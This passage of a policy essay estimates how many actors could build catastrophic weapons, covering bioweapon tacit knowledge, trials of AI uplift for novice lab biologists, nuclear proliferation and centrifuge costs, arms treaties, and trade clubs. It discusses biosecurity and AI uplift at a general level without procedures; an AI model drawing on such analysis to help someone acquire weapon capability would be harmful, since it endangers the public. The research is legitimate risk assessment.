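Nobody seems to have directly estimated how many people could build a biological weapon. Sotos, whose formula for the survival of civilization depends on such a number, used the number of people who publish biomedical papers. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) counts students instead. It cites US government statistics that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and adds that 7,500 students, some still at school, compete each year in iGEM, a contest to engineer new biological systems.

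Jia and colleagues, who work at the biosecurity organization SecureBio, use these figures to show that basic laboratory skill is common, not to count dangerous people. The figures would be poor for that purpose because they include some biology graduates who have hardly worked in a laboratory and omit people with other degrees and people from other countries.

The count also depends heavily on how much skill is necessary. If American universities had awarded degrees at the 2022 rate for 30 years, there would be about four million graduates. Suppose one person in a million would use a catastrophic weapon. The chance that at least one graduate was both able and willing would be 33 per cent if a tenth of them had the necessary skills, and 0.4 per cent if one in a thousand did.

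### What the Soviet Union and Aum Shinrikyo could not simply buy

Some skills are hard to learn from a text. A cook can follow a bread recipe exactly and still ruin the loaf, because the recipe doesn't describe how the dough should feel. Researchers call these skills *tacit knowledge*. People acquire them by practice, usually alongside someone who already has them.

In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, the biosecurity scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a lack of this kind of knowledge, and of the organization needed to share it, has limited biological weapons programmes more than a lack of materials. Success depends on how managers divide the work, whether specialists talk to each other, and whether a team stays together long enough to learn from its failures. Even a government that can buy equipment in a few months may need years to build such a team.

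The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, drawing on a superpower's budget and its own universities and employing tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites. It did produce weapons, so a determined state could overcome the barrier. But it took decades, and even experienced staff made serious mistakes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

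The programme was also illegal under the Biological Weapons Convention, so the government had to hide it, partly behind civilian institutes whose staff often did not know what their colleagues elsewhere were doing. Ouagrham-Gormley thinks such secrecy is a significant handicap, because people who can't discuss their work can't pass on what they have learned. If she is right, a ban makes the capability harder to acquire for anyone who breaks it, even if nobody catches them. Barrett's model leaves out this advantage of treaties, since defectors in it get the full benefit of defecting.

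The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had no state behind it, but it had assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars and recruited science graduates to work on weapons. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls its biological programme the most extensive known of any non-state group. The cult tried several times to spread disease in the early 1990s, but none of these attempts is known to have killed anyone. It had more success with chemical weapons, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people.

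Ouagrham-Gormley finds the same organizational problems in Aum's programme as in much larger ones. The case shows that wealth and a few science degrees were not enough. But it is only one case, from over 30 years ago, and the group was badly managed. A calmer group with the same money might have done better.

The anthrax letters sent to American journalists and politicians in 2001 killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a single scientist at a US Army laboratory, who died before he could stand trial. If that is correct, an expert with no significant funding did more harm with biological weapons than a rich cult, and he needed no organization of his own because his employer had already trained and equipped him.

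Jia and colleagues object that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. By their estimate, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a whole procedure in weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier, but they think the simplest ways to misuse biology don't require it. Outsiders can't easily check that claim, because the evidence for it would be dangerous to publish.

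The two sides may also be talking about different weapons. The Soviet Union wanted large, reliable arsenals that an army could store and use, and building them raised many problems that a person trying to start one epidemic would not face. The Soviet programme's experience is therefore better evidence of the expertise a state needs than of what an individual needs.

### Can AI replace a teacher?

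If what a beginner lacks is advice from someone with experience, an AI model might supply it cheaply. By early 2025, the models had the book knowledge. According to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was still unclear whether a beginner could use that knowledge.

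Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested this with written and computer-based problems. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, from backgrounds such as English and philosophy, answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between using several leading AI models and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long computer-based task, either with or without AI. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the researchers found that AI raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. On a virology test, beginners with AI scored 28 per cent, beginners without it 5 per cent, and experts without it 22 per cent.

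The beginners with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that both groups took. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the beginners generally had plenty of time. The AI models alone often scored higher than the beginners using them, so the beginners were probably not getting the best out of the models. Nearly 90 per cent of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

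The effect is similar for planning laboratory work. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan for one demanding virology procedure, compared with those who had only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of how well novices carry out the work in a physical laboratory with help from AI. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Half, chosen at random, could use the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other half had only the internet.

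The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory, but their only training was in safety and a short course on using AI. The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks.

| Share completing the three central tasks | Internet only | With AI |
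|---|---|---|
| What the researchers assumed in planning | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| What experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| What happened | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people succeeded without AI and four with it. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone do a task is the closest substitute for having a teacher. Over the weeks, people with AI lost confidence in its usefulness, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

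AI may have helped despite this result. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. On the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

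Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult, because laboratories traditionally teach it in person, yet more than half of the beginners without AI managed it using only the internet. This supports Jia and colleagues' view that some tacit skills are easy to pick up. The 6 per cent success rate on the central tasks is low, but at that rate about 60,000 of a million beginners would complete them if given the same laboratory and the same eight weeks.

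That overstates the danger, because the trial left out some of the hardest parts. Participants did not have to find a laboratory, obtain materials or hide their work. They also did each task separately, starting from supplied materials, so even those who passed all three had not shown they could complete a real project from start to finish.

### What newer models might change

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, from SecureBio and the research organization RAND, went back to the trial's records to see where people had failed. Their paper, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked at one task that began with planning on a computer and ended with manual work. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got far enough to request materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen the right materials, and only 12 went on to succeed, which made the manual work look like the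 main obstacle.

Rodriguez and colleagues found from the participants' notebooks that many people had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 participants had a plan that could have worked, and the others often lacked one because the AI had given them bad advice. Twelve of the 29 succeeded, or 41 per cent, about twice the 21 per cent that the original count implies. People who planned correctly were probably more able in general, so better advice would not have raised everyone else to 41 per cent. Still, bad advice explains some of what looked like a lack of manual skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

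AISI's internal studies suggest that AI helps beginners more than Hong and colleagues found. Beginners with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the cell-growing task and did not find it. AISI gives no success rates for these studies, so it is hard to tell whether the difference comes from the tasks, the models or the amount of help people had.

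Most tests of the newest models do not involve beginners. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks in which a model has to interpret raw experimental data, including the failed experiments and ambiguous images that published papers tend to omit. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone, using harmless organisms. Both are closer to real laboratory work than an exam is. But a model that interprets results well may still be unable to help a beginner correct mistakes in physical technique, and Rodriguez and colleagues still describe trials with more advanced models as future work.

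Automation could matter more than better advice. If a robot can handle the samples and a model can direct the robot, the user needs neither the manual skill nor the judgement of an experienced biologist. People could then buy the skill they lack, and its price could fall as other prices have. The number of capable actors hardly changed while DNA got a thousand times cheaper, but it might then grow quickly.

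If more people had the necessary skills, disasters would not necessarily increase in proportion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters considered what it would mean if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made beginners five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The result is hypothetical, and the forecasters had greatly overestimated the success rates in the real trial.

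### How few have tried

Very few groups are known to have attempted a biological attack meant to kill many people. Bleek counts Aum's programme and the 2001 letters as the only two known non-state efforts of their kind. The list is still short under a broader definition, which could add al-Qaeda, which began work on anthrax in Afghanistan before 2001 but produced no weapon, and a religious commune in Oregon that made about 750 people ill in 1984 by contaminating restaurant food. The commune was trying to influence a local election and killed nobody.

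The small number of attempted biological attacks may understate how many people have wanted to carry one out. The Norwegian terrorist Anders Behring Breivik advocated biological weapons in his manifesto, but no evidence has emerged that he had any or could have made them. He used a bomb and guns instead. Counts of biological attacks omit people like him, who might have used biological weapons if they had been easier to make.

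AI companies can now see some of what people ask their models for, but requests are difficult to interpret. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked several attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes one request for help with a grant application for work that would make a virus more harmful. A grant application usually suggests legitimate research, and scientists do sometimes study how viruses become more dangerous. Anthropic could not tell whether the purpose was legitimate, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026).

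The record also contains too few events to give a reliable rate. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people have had the relevant skills for the past 30 years and that only one, the sender of the 2001 letters, has used them to attack. That is one attack in 30 million person-years. If 100,000 people could each end civilization and attacked at that rate, Sotos's formula would give a median survival time of about 200 years. But with only one event, the usual 95 per cent confidence limits on the rate run from one attack in about 5 million person-years to one in more than a billion, which puts the median survival time between 37 years and about 8,000.

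More years of data would narrow that range only for the people the record covers, who are nearly all trained biologists. Amodei worries about untrained people. They might attack at a much higher rate, and so far hardly any of them have been able to try.

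## What weapons treaties show about numbers

Weapons bans that nearly every state has joined seem to have lasted better than the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow. If cooperation got harder as the number of parties grew, we would expect the opposite.

| Treaty | Original or current parties | Means of checking | Best-known breach | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 1972 (missile defences) | 2 | Satellites | A Soviet radar station | Ended in 2002, when the US left |
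| INF Treaty, 1987 (intermediate-range missiles) | 2 | Satellites, and inspections until 2001 | A Russian cruise missile | Ended in 2019, when the US left |
| START I, 1991 (long-range weapons) | 2 | Inspections and shared data | Minor disputes | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 (long-range weapons) | 2 | Inspections and shared data | Russia's refusal of inspections | Expired in February 2026 |
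| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | About 190 | Inspections of states without nuclear weapons | North Korea's bomb programme | In force |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Nearly 190 | None | The Soviet weapons programme | In force |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 193 | Inspections | Syria's use of nerve gas | In force |

All three of the large treaties survive, but none of the four bilateral ones does. However, as Downs and colleagues warned, a treaty can last because it requires little of its members, so survival does not prove that a treaty has succeeded.

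### Treaties between two powers

The bilateral treaties required large cuts. The INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, and the US Defense Department credits START I with the "largest arms control reductions in history", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). The Moscow Treaty of 2002 then set a range of 1,700 to 2,200 deployed long-range warheads for each side, and New START lowered the limit to 1,550. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) attributes the American and Russian cuts to this series of agreements.

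The treaties probably deserve only part of the credit. The biggest cuts came as the Cold War ended, when both governments wanted fewer weapons anyway. In the autumn of 1991, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that he would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty. *Lamentations for the New START Treaty are immaterial*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues that any treaty is only as strong as the political will to observe it.

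That will had been fading for years before New START expired. The two countries stopped inspecting each other in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let American inspectors return, according to the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to keep to the numerical limits. In September 2025 he offered to observe them for another year, without verification. Donald Trump told a reporter this "sounds like a good idea to me", but apparently never replied, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Since 5 February 2026, no legally binding agreement has limited how many long-range nuclear weapons either country deploys.

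Either party to a two-party treaty can end it by withdrawing. The United States withdrew from two of the four treaties in the table, the ABM and INF treaties. The four together lasted fewer than 200 party-years (one party-year is one state's membership for one year). The NPT has lost one member, North Korea, in roughly 8,000 party-years. Three withdrawals are too few to compare the rates precisely, but the rate was far higher for the two-party treaties. The most likely explanation is that most NPT members have never much wanted a bomb, so they give up little by staying in, while the ABM and INF treaties barred the two superpowers from building weapons they did want.

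Verification was hard even with only two parties. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would accept three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States was asking for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from a seismologist, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which would have needed inspectors. Daley draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures a rival can also show it where to strike. That problem exists between two states as much as among 200.

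Adding a third party has proved harder still, though perhaps less because there are three parties than because their arsenals are so unequal. China has more than 600 warheads, and the United States and Russia are each believed to have over 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). A freeze at current levels would lock in China's smaller arsenal, while New START's old limit would let China more than double its arsenal. When the three countries' leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they agreed that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks.

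### Two universal bans, one with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention are useful to compare because each bans a whole category of weapon and has around 190 parties. The chemical convention has a permanent body of inspectors in The Hague, who verified that by July 2023 its members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. No bilateral nuclear treaty has eliminated all of its parties' nuclear weapons.

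However, about 68,000 of those tonnes were Russian or American, and the two governments had agreed in 1990, before the convention existed, to destroy most of their stocks. Hardin's *k*, the size of the smallest group whose cooperation is enough, was therefore close to two for most of the destruction. The other 191 members mattered more for preventing new stockpiles.

Inspectors have been better at exposing breaches than at preventing them. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, shortly after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators later concluded that its air force went on to use sarin and chlorine. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a mild penalty for a government fighting for survival.

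The Biological Weapons Convention has never had inspectors. Its members spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it feared exposing its companies' trade secrets and doubted that inspectors would catch violators. Biology is also hard to inspect because a vaccine laboratory has much of the equipment a weapons programme would use.

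The Soviet Union committed the worst known breach of the convention, expanding its secret weapons programme after the convention took effect. It had helped to draft the convention and was one of the three governments that administered its membership. The breach had little to do with how many states had joined, since a treaty between the Soviet Union and the United States alone would have failed in the same way. It mostly counts against treaties without verification, though it could have counted against universal treaties if the violator had been one of the smaller members.

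### Cheaper centrifuges, few new bombs

Nuclear weapons provide the best evidence about falling capability costs, because they got much cheaper to build while the NPT was in force. Forecasters in the 1960s expected them to spread quickly. At a press conference in March 1963, when four states had the bomb, President John F. Kennedy feared that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were six in 1970, and seven in 1975 if India counts, having tested a device the year before. More than 30 states have explored building nuclear weapons at some time, and nine have them today.

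The forecast was wrong even though bombs became easier to make. The slow, expensive step is *enrichment*, which raises the share of uranium atoms that can sustain a chain reaction. During the Second World War, one plant at Oak Ridge covered 44 acres and employed some 12,000 people at its peak. The nuclear scientist R. Scott Kemp, quoted in the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), compares it with a plant that uses gas centrifuges, a technology that had matured by the 1960s. A few dozen people could build such a plant in a space the size of a school cafeteria, and it would produce enough material for a bomb a year. In 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

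The United States spent about $18 billion in 1996 dollars on Oak Ridge and Hanford. Adjusted for inflation, that is more than a thousand times the price of Kemp's plant. The wartime sites were built to produce much more material, but the cost of getting started had still fallen greatly.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, concludes that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or any material that export controls could block. A hidden plant is also very hard to detect. He studied the history of about 20 national centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he counted 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and technical resources. If he is right, the export controls that the main nuclear exporters coordinate through the Nuclear Suppliers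 Group can delay a determined state but probably can't stop it.

Supply may matter more than this suggests. Pakistan's programme began with centrifuge designs that the metallurgist A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands, and Iran, Libya and North Korea all bought from his network. Foreign help must have been useful to these countries, even if they could have managed without it. Gheorghe, who studies the nuclear market, finds that intense competition among suppliers in the 1950s played a key role in India's programme, and that by the 1970s competition seemed likely to help other countries too. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a LobeLog review of Kemp's article, a former diplomat finds Kemp's research impressive but doubts that it will settle an argument that has divided American nuclear experts since 1945.

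Kemp himself says one part, running a research programme, is still hard. In an MIT News interview, *3 Questions*, he says domestic politics and bureaucracy seem to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq. Ouagrham-Gormley found the same kind of obstacle in biological weapons programmes.

One bomb's worth of material a year is also far too little to destroy civilization. After ten years, the cafeteria-sized plant would have produced enough for about ten bombs. Many of the states on Kemp's list could therefore build a nuclear weapon without being capable actors in the strict sense. They could become capable actors by building many such plants, but that would cost more and be harder to hide.

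Even so, nuclear history supports the third premise of the argument about falling costs, that cheaper means put a weapon within reach of more actors. It gives much less support to the fourth, that treaties then fail. The technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, according to Kemp. Since 1990, only North Korea has clearly joined the states with nuclear weapons, so something other than technical difficulty was holding the others back.

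### Why capable states held back

Many of the states that did without nuclear weapons had a powerful ally that protected them and could withdraw that protection. The United States promised to defend West Germany, Japan and South Korea, with nuclear weapons if necessary. In the mid-1970s it warned South Korea that its nuclear plans put the alliance at risk, and South Korea cancelled its order for a French plant that would have produced plutonium. In 1988 the United States forced Taiwan to shut down the reactor at the centre of its nuclear programme. Bell (2023), which summarizes research on American policy, counts both cases among that policy's successes, along with West Germany and Sweden. The same research finds that the threat of sanctions deterred some states from starting a nuclear weapons programme.

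Domestic politics mattered too. Sweden had a serious nuclear weapons project in the 1950s, but the idea split the governing party, and the country gave it up in the 1960s. Argentina and Brazil ended their nuclear rivalry around 1990, after civilian governments replaced military rule. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them as apartheid was ending. Each government had its own reasons for coming to see a bomb as a burden, and a treaty gave it a respectable way to renounce one.

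Kemp thinks that most capable states are satisfied with knowing they could build a weapon if they needed one. Italy, for instance, developed centrifuges and went no further. A state with good trade and security ties to the United States, and no urgent threat, would give up a great deal for a bomb it might never use. He also thinks shame has some effect, and would like governments to treat nuclear weapons as they treat chemical and biological ones. He cites chemical weapons as a precedent, saying that only a few dictators ever built them and that their regimes collapsed. But the two superpowers had the largest chemical arsenals, so the precedent is weaker than he suggests.

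### The superpowers as a cartel

The United States and the Soviet Union competed over almost everything else, but both eventually worked to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019) describes how, in the 1950s, each first dropped its secrecy and shared nuclear technology with allies such as France and China. Soon afterwards they helped to create the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

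In Coe and Vaynman's (2015) theory, the NPT combines a grand bargain with a cartel. In the bargain, states without nuclear weapons agree not to build them in return for help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise that the nuclear powers will work towards disarmament. Most governments are satisfied with this, and the two superpowers act as a cartel to coerce those that refuse. The theory holds that the most determined states would build bombs if they weren't coerced, and that there would be too many states to coerce if the bargain didn't satisfy most of them.

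Suppose that coercing one unwilling state to forgo the bomb costs the superpowers $10 billion, and that stopping the spread is worth $100 billion to them. They can then afford to coerce up to ten states. If 30 states could build a bomb and one in ten is unwilling to forgo it, the superpowers have to coerce three. If cheaper technology raises the number of potential builders to 180 and the same proportion is unwilling, they have to coerce 18, which costs $180 billion, more than stopping the spread is worth to them. To leave no more than ten states to coerce, about 94 per cent of potential builders would have to accept the bargain, compared with two thirds when there were 30.

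In Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, the superpowers supplement a treaty open to all with an optimal mix of threats and bribes. This resembles the earlier example in which an exposed state paid others to give up a weapon, except that the superpowers don't have to pay everyone the same amount. These private deals can make a universal treaty cheaper to run, because only the difficult cases need special terms.

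Coe and Vaynman support their theory with evidence from the negotiation of the NPT and data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. Contrary to earlier studies, they conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. Historians disagree about why the cartel formed. Coe and Vaynman emphasize the trouble France caused within NATO and China caused the Soviet Union. In a review for the International Security Studies Forum, the historian Leopoldo Nuti gives more weight to Soviet fears of a West German bomb and to the parity of the US and Soviet arsenals, which left both countries vulnerable.

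The cartel also made exceptions when its members had other priorities. In the 1980s the United States largely tolerated Pakistan's nuclear programme because it wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Bell mentions deals to keep the Israeli, South African and Pakistani arsenals out of public view, which limited the damage but did not disarm those countries.

On this account, the NPT has been working more like an agreement between two powers, with most of the other 188 parties willing to go along, than one among 190 equals. If so, it depends heavily on those two continuing to cooperate. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, a brief on the looming arms race between the United States, China and Russia, warns that this race would erode the whole regime.

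The NPT already shows signs of strain. In May 2026, after four weeks of talks, diplomats from 130 states failed to agree on a final document for its five-yearly review, the third failure in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence about Iran never acquiring nuclear weapons, but Iran refused and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the 2015 and 2022 reviews had also each deadlocked over a single regional dispute.

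These failures do look like an effect of numbers, since the reviews work by consensus and each extra member adds its own disputes. But members remain bound by the treaty whether or not they agree on a document. A second withdrawal would be more serious. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that Iranian members of parliament were debating one in November 2026. By 23 November they had registered bills to leave, according to Tserkovny (2026) in the Russian magazine *Profile*. If Iran left and built a bomb, neighbours that had been content with the option of building one might reconsider.

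### How far the nuclear record carries over

The NPT's level of success would not be good enough for every weapon. Since the treaty opened for signature in 1968, at least four states have built nuclear weapons: South Africa, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The world survived because a few more small arsenals do not by themselves end civilization. If any one owner could use a weapon to end civilization, even one new owner might well be too many.

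The price of entry also took decades to fall a thousandfold, which gave diplomats time to negotiate the NPT, set up inspections and learn which threats worked. At the 13-fold yearly fall that Roodman and Bye measured for AI answers, the same reduction would take less than three years. Chemistry, biology and AI will not all follow that curve, but an institution that developed as slowly as the NPT would be late for anything that did.

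Most importantly, nearly everything that restrained the potential nuclear states works only on states. A government has an alliance to lose, exports that others can refuse to buy, and territory that others can monitor and, as a last resort, bomb. It usually expects to exist in ten years and cares what happens then. Diplomats can also find out what it wants, because they know how to reach its officials.

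A small group may have none of these. Aum Shinrikyo had enough money to pay for Kemp's $20 million plant many times over, and in 1993 it bought a ranch in Western Australia, partly to look for uranium. It never came close to a bomb, because it lacked the material, the organization and probably the patience. But no government held it back with a guarantee or a threat of sanctions, and apparently none knew before the 1995 Tokyo attack that it wanted nuclear weapons.

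## Clubs that impose rules on non-members

The superpowers discouraged several states from building nuclear weapons by controlling things those states wanted, such as military protection and trade. A *club* is a group of states that shares benefits among its members and can shut others out. It can apply similar pressure by agreeing on a standing rule and making access to its members' markets, banks or technology depend on following it.

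A club can leave out some capable states, but it must control something they want more than the forbidden weapon. Cheaper computing or DNA synthesis might double the number of capable states while the same few governments still host the largest markets and banks. A treaty among the original capable states would then cover only half of the capable states, but a club might still have leverage over all of them.

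### When an outsider will join

An outsider gains by accepting the rule if exclusion would cost it more than compliance. Let *L* be its loss from exclusion, *K* the cost of compliance and *G* whatever it gains from its own compliance. It will join if

*L* > *K* − *G*.

Suppose a club of countries requires every laboratory that makes DNA to have a licence, and refuses to trade in biotechnology with countries that have no such law. Licensing would cost one outside country $3 billion a year and prevent $500 million a year in accident losses, a net cost of $2.5 billion. Exclusion from the whole world market would cost that country $10 billion a year, and exclusion from part of the market would cost a proportional amount. Once the club has more than a quarter of the market, exclusion would cost the country more than the net cost of licensing, so it will join.

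Each new member makes exclusion more expensive for the remaining outsiders. Suppose ten outsiders have equal shares of the market not held by the founders, and their net costs of joining are $2.5 billion, $3 billion and so on up to $7 billion. If the founders have 30 per cent of the market, exclusion costs each outsider $3 billion, enough to bring in the first. Adding that outsider's market raises the cost of exclusion to $3.7 billion, which brings in the second, and eventually all ten join. If the founders have only 20 per cent, exclusion costs $2 billion and nobody joins.

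In Barrett's model of ordinary treaties, every country that cooperates adds to what a defector can enjoy for free. Safety from a catastrophe reaches members and outsiders alike, so a club can escape this problem only by withholding something else. Stone and colleagues give the example of Monaco, which contributed nothing to the common defence during the Cold War. The United States had no practical way to abandon it to the Soviet Union, because the defence of western Europe covered Monaco anyway. Trade is much easier to withhold, though members also lose customers and suppliers when they withhold it.

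### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus worked out the best-known design in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Each member sets a carbon price at or above an agreed minimum, such as $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, by whatever method it likes. Members charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, including goods whose production caused little pollution. The tariff is meant to make countries join, so a simple rate on all goods works better than a complicated one on polluting goods.

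Barrett found that suspending a treaty to punish a defector also hurts the punishers. A small tariff can avoid this problem. It can benefit a large importing region, because foreign sellers cut their prices to keep their customers, so members have a reason to carry out a threat to impose one.

Nordhaus illustrates the choice with the United States, assuming that the other high-income countries have already joined, the carbon price is $25 and the tariff is 4 per cent. All figures are per year, at 2011 incomes and prices. Without a tariff, the United States would be $1.2 billion worse off by joining than if nobody had cut emissions, and $7 billion better off by staying out. The net cost of joining, *K* − *G* in the condition above, is therefore $8.2 billion. With the tariff, staying out costs the United States $15.6 billion in trade, and joining brings it $36.7 billion, mostly from the tariffs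 it charges the remaining outsiders. *L* is the sum of the two, $52.3 billion, so joining leaves the United States $44.1 billion better off than staying out.

Most of that inducement disappears once no outsiders are left to tax. But if every other region had joined, even a 2 per cent tariff would make leaving cost the United States about $10 billion a year in trade, slightly more than it would save by leaving.

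Nordhaus ran the model for 15 regions, four carbon prices and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent.

| Carbon price per ton | Cut in emissions if all regions join | What the tariff achieves |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All or nearly all join at 2% or more |
| $25 | 18% | All or nearly all join at 2% or more |
| $50 | 36% | Over 90% of the possible gains at 5% or more |
| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even at 10% |

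Without a tariff, no region joins the club at any carbon price. When Nordhaus started the model with the original members of the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty with no such penalty, every simulation ended with each country acting only in its own interest.

The weak result at $100 matters more for catastrophic weapons than the good results at lower prices. In the model, the cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of the cut, so a cut four times as deep costs about 16 times as much, but the penalty for staying out of the club does not grow with the cut. A modest tariff could therefore probably persuade a government to license laboratories, but not to give up an AI system that it expected to decide the next war.

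Partial participation also helps much less against such weapons. At a carbon price of $50 and a tariff of 6 per cent, two regions stay out of Nordhaus's club, which still produces gains of $228 billion a year. If any one state could cause the catastrophe, two outsiders might leave everyone almost as exposed as before. The regions most likely to stay out of the climate club are those with carbon-intensive output. With a weapon, the outsiders would presumably be the states that most wanted it or had the least trade to lose.

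### The case for starting small

The tariff is only one reason to begin with a few states. A *minilateral regime* is a set of rules made by only the few states that matter most for a problem. The political economist Miles Kahler coined the word "minilateralism" in 1992, according to *New Multilateralism* (2021), and the journalist Moisés Naím popularized it.

Naím proposes in *Minilateralism* to invite the smallest number of countries that can have the largest effect on a problem, which he calls the "magic number". It is about 20 for trade, because the G20 accounts for 85 per cent of the world economy, and about 20 for climate change, because the 20 largest polluters produce 75 per cent of greenhouse gases. For nuclear proliferation he puts it at 21, which covers every nuclear state and several other powers that care about the issue. Any other country could join later by accepting the rules.

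In *Should countries club together to tackle climate change* (2015), the political scientist David Victor prefers groups of five to twelve countries. He would start with countries that are enthusiastic about cutting emissions and have them offer exclusive benefits, such as low tariffs on clean technology, to draw in reluctant ones. Members could also pledge to do more if others did. In *What the Framework Convention on Climate Change Teaches Us About Cooperation* (2016), he argues that talks among all states end in deadlock or in terms weak enough for the least ambitious to accept. World trade rules instead grew from simple agreements in the 1940s that suited their parties' interests.

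Limiting talks to a few countries does not guarantee an agreement. Falkner, Nasiritousi and Reischl (2021), in *Climate clubs*, give the example of the Major Economies Forum, which brought together 17 large economies from 2009. After that year's Copenhagen conference it was mostly a discussion group, and it never agreed on actual emissions cuts. Falkner and colleagues distinguish clubs that only declare a shared aim, clubs in which major powers bargain, and clubs that use benefits and penalties to change what members and outsiders want. They consider clubs with penalties the hardest to create, and think Nordhaus explains how one would work but not how governments would come to agree to it.

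Falling costs affect these designs differently. Naím's number is the number of states whose own conduct causes the problem, so it rises as more states become capable. A club with penalties needs enough market power, and that requirement does not necessarily change when a weapon gets cheaper.

### The ozone treaty's trade bans

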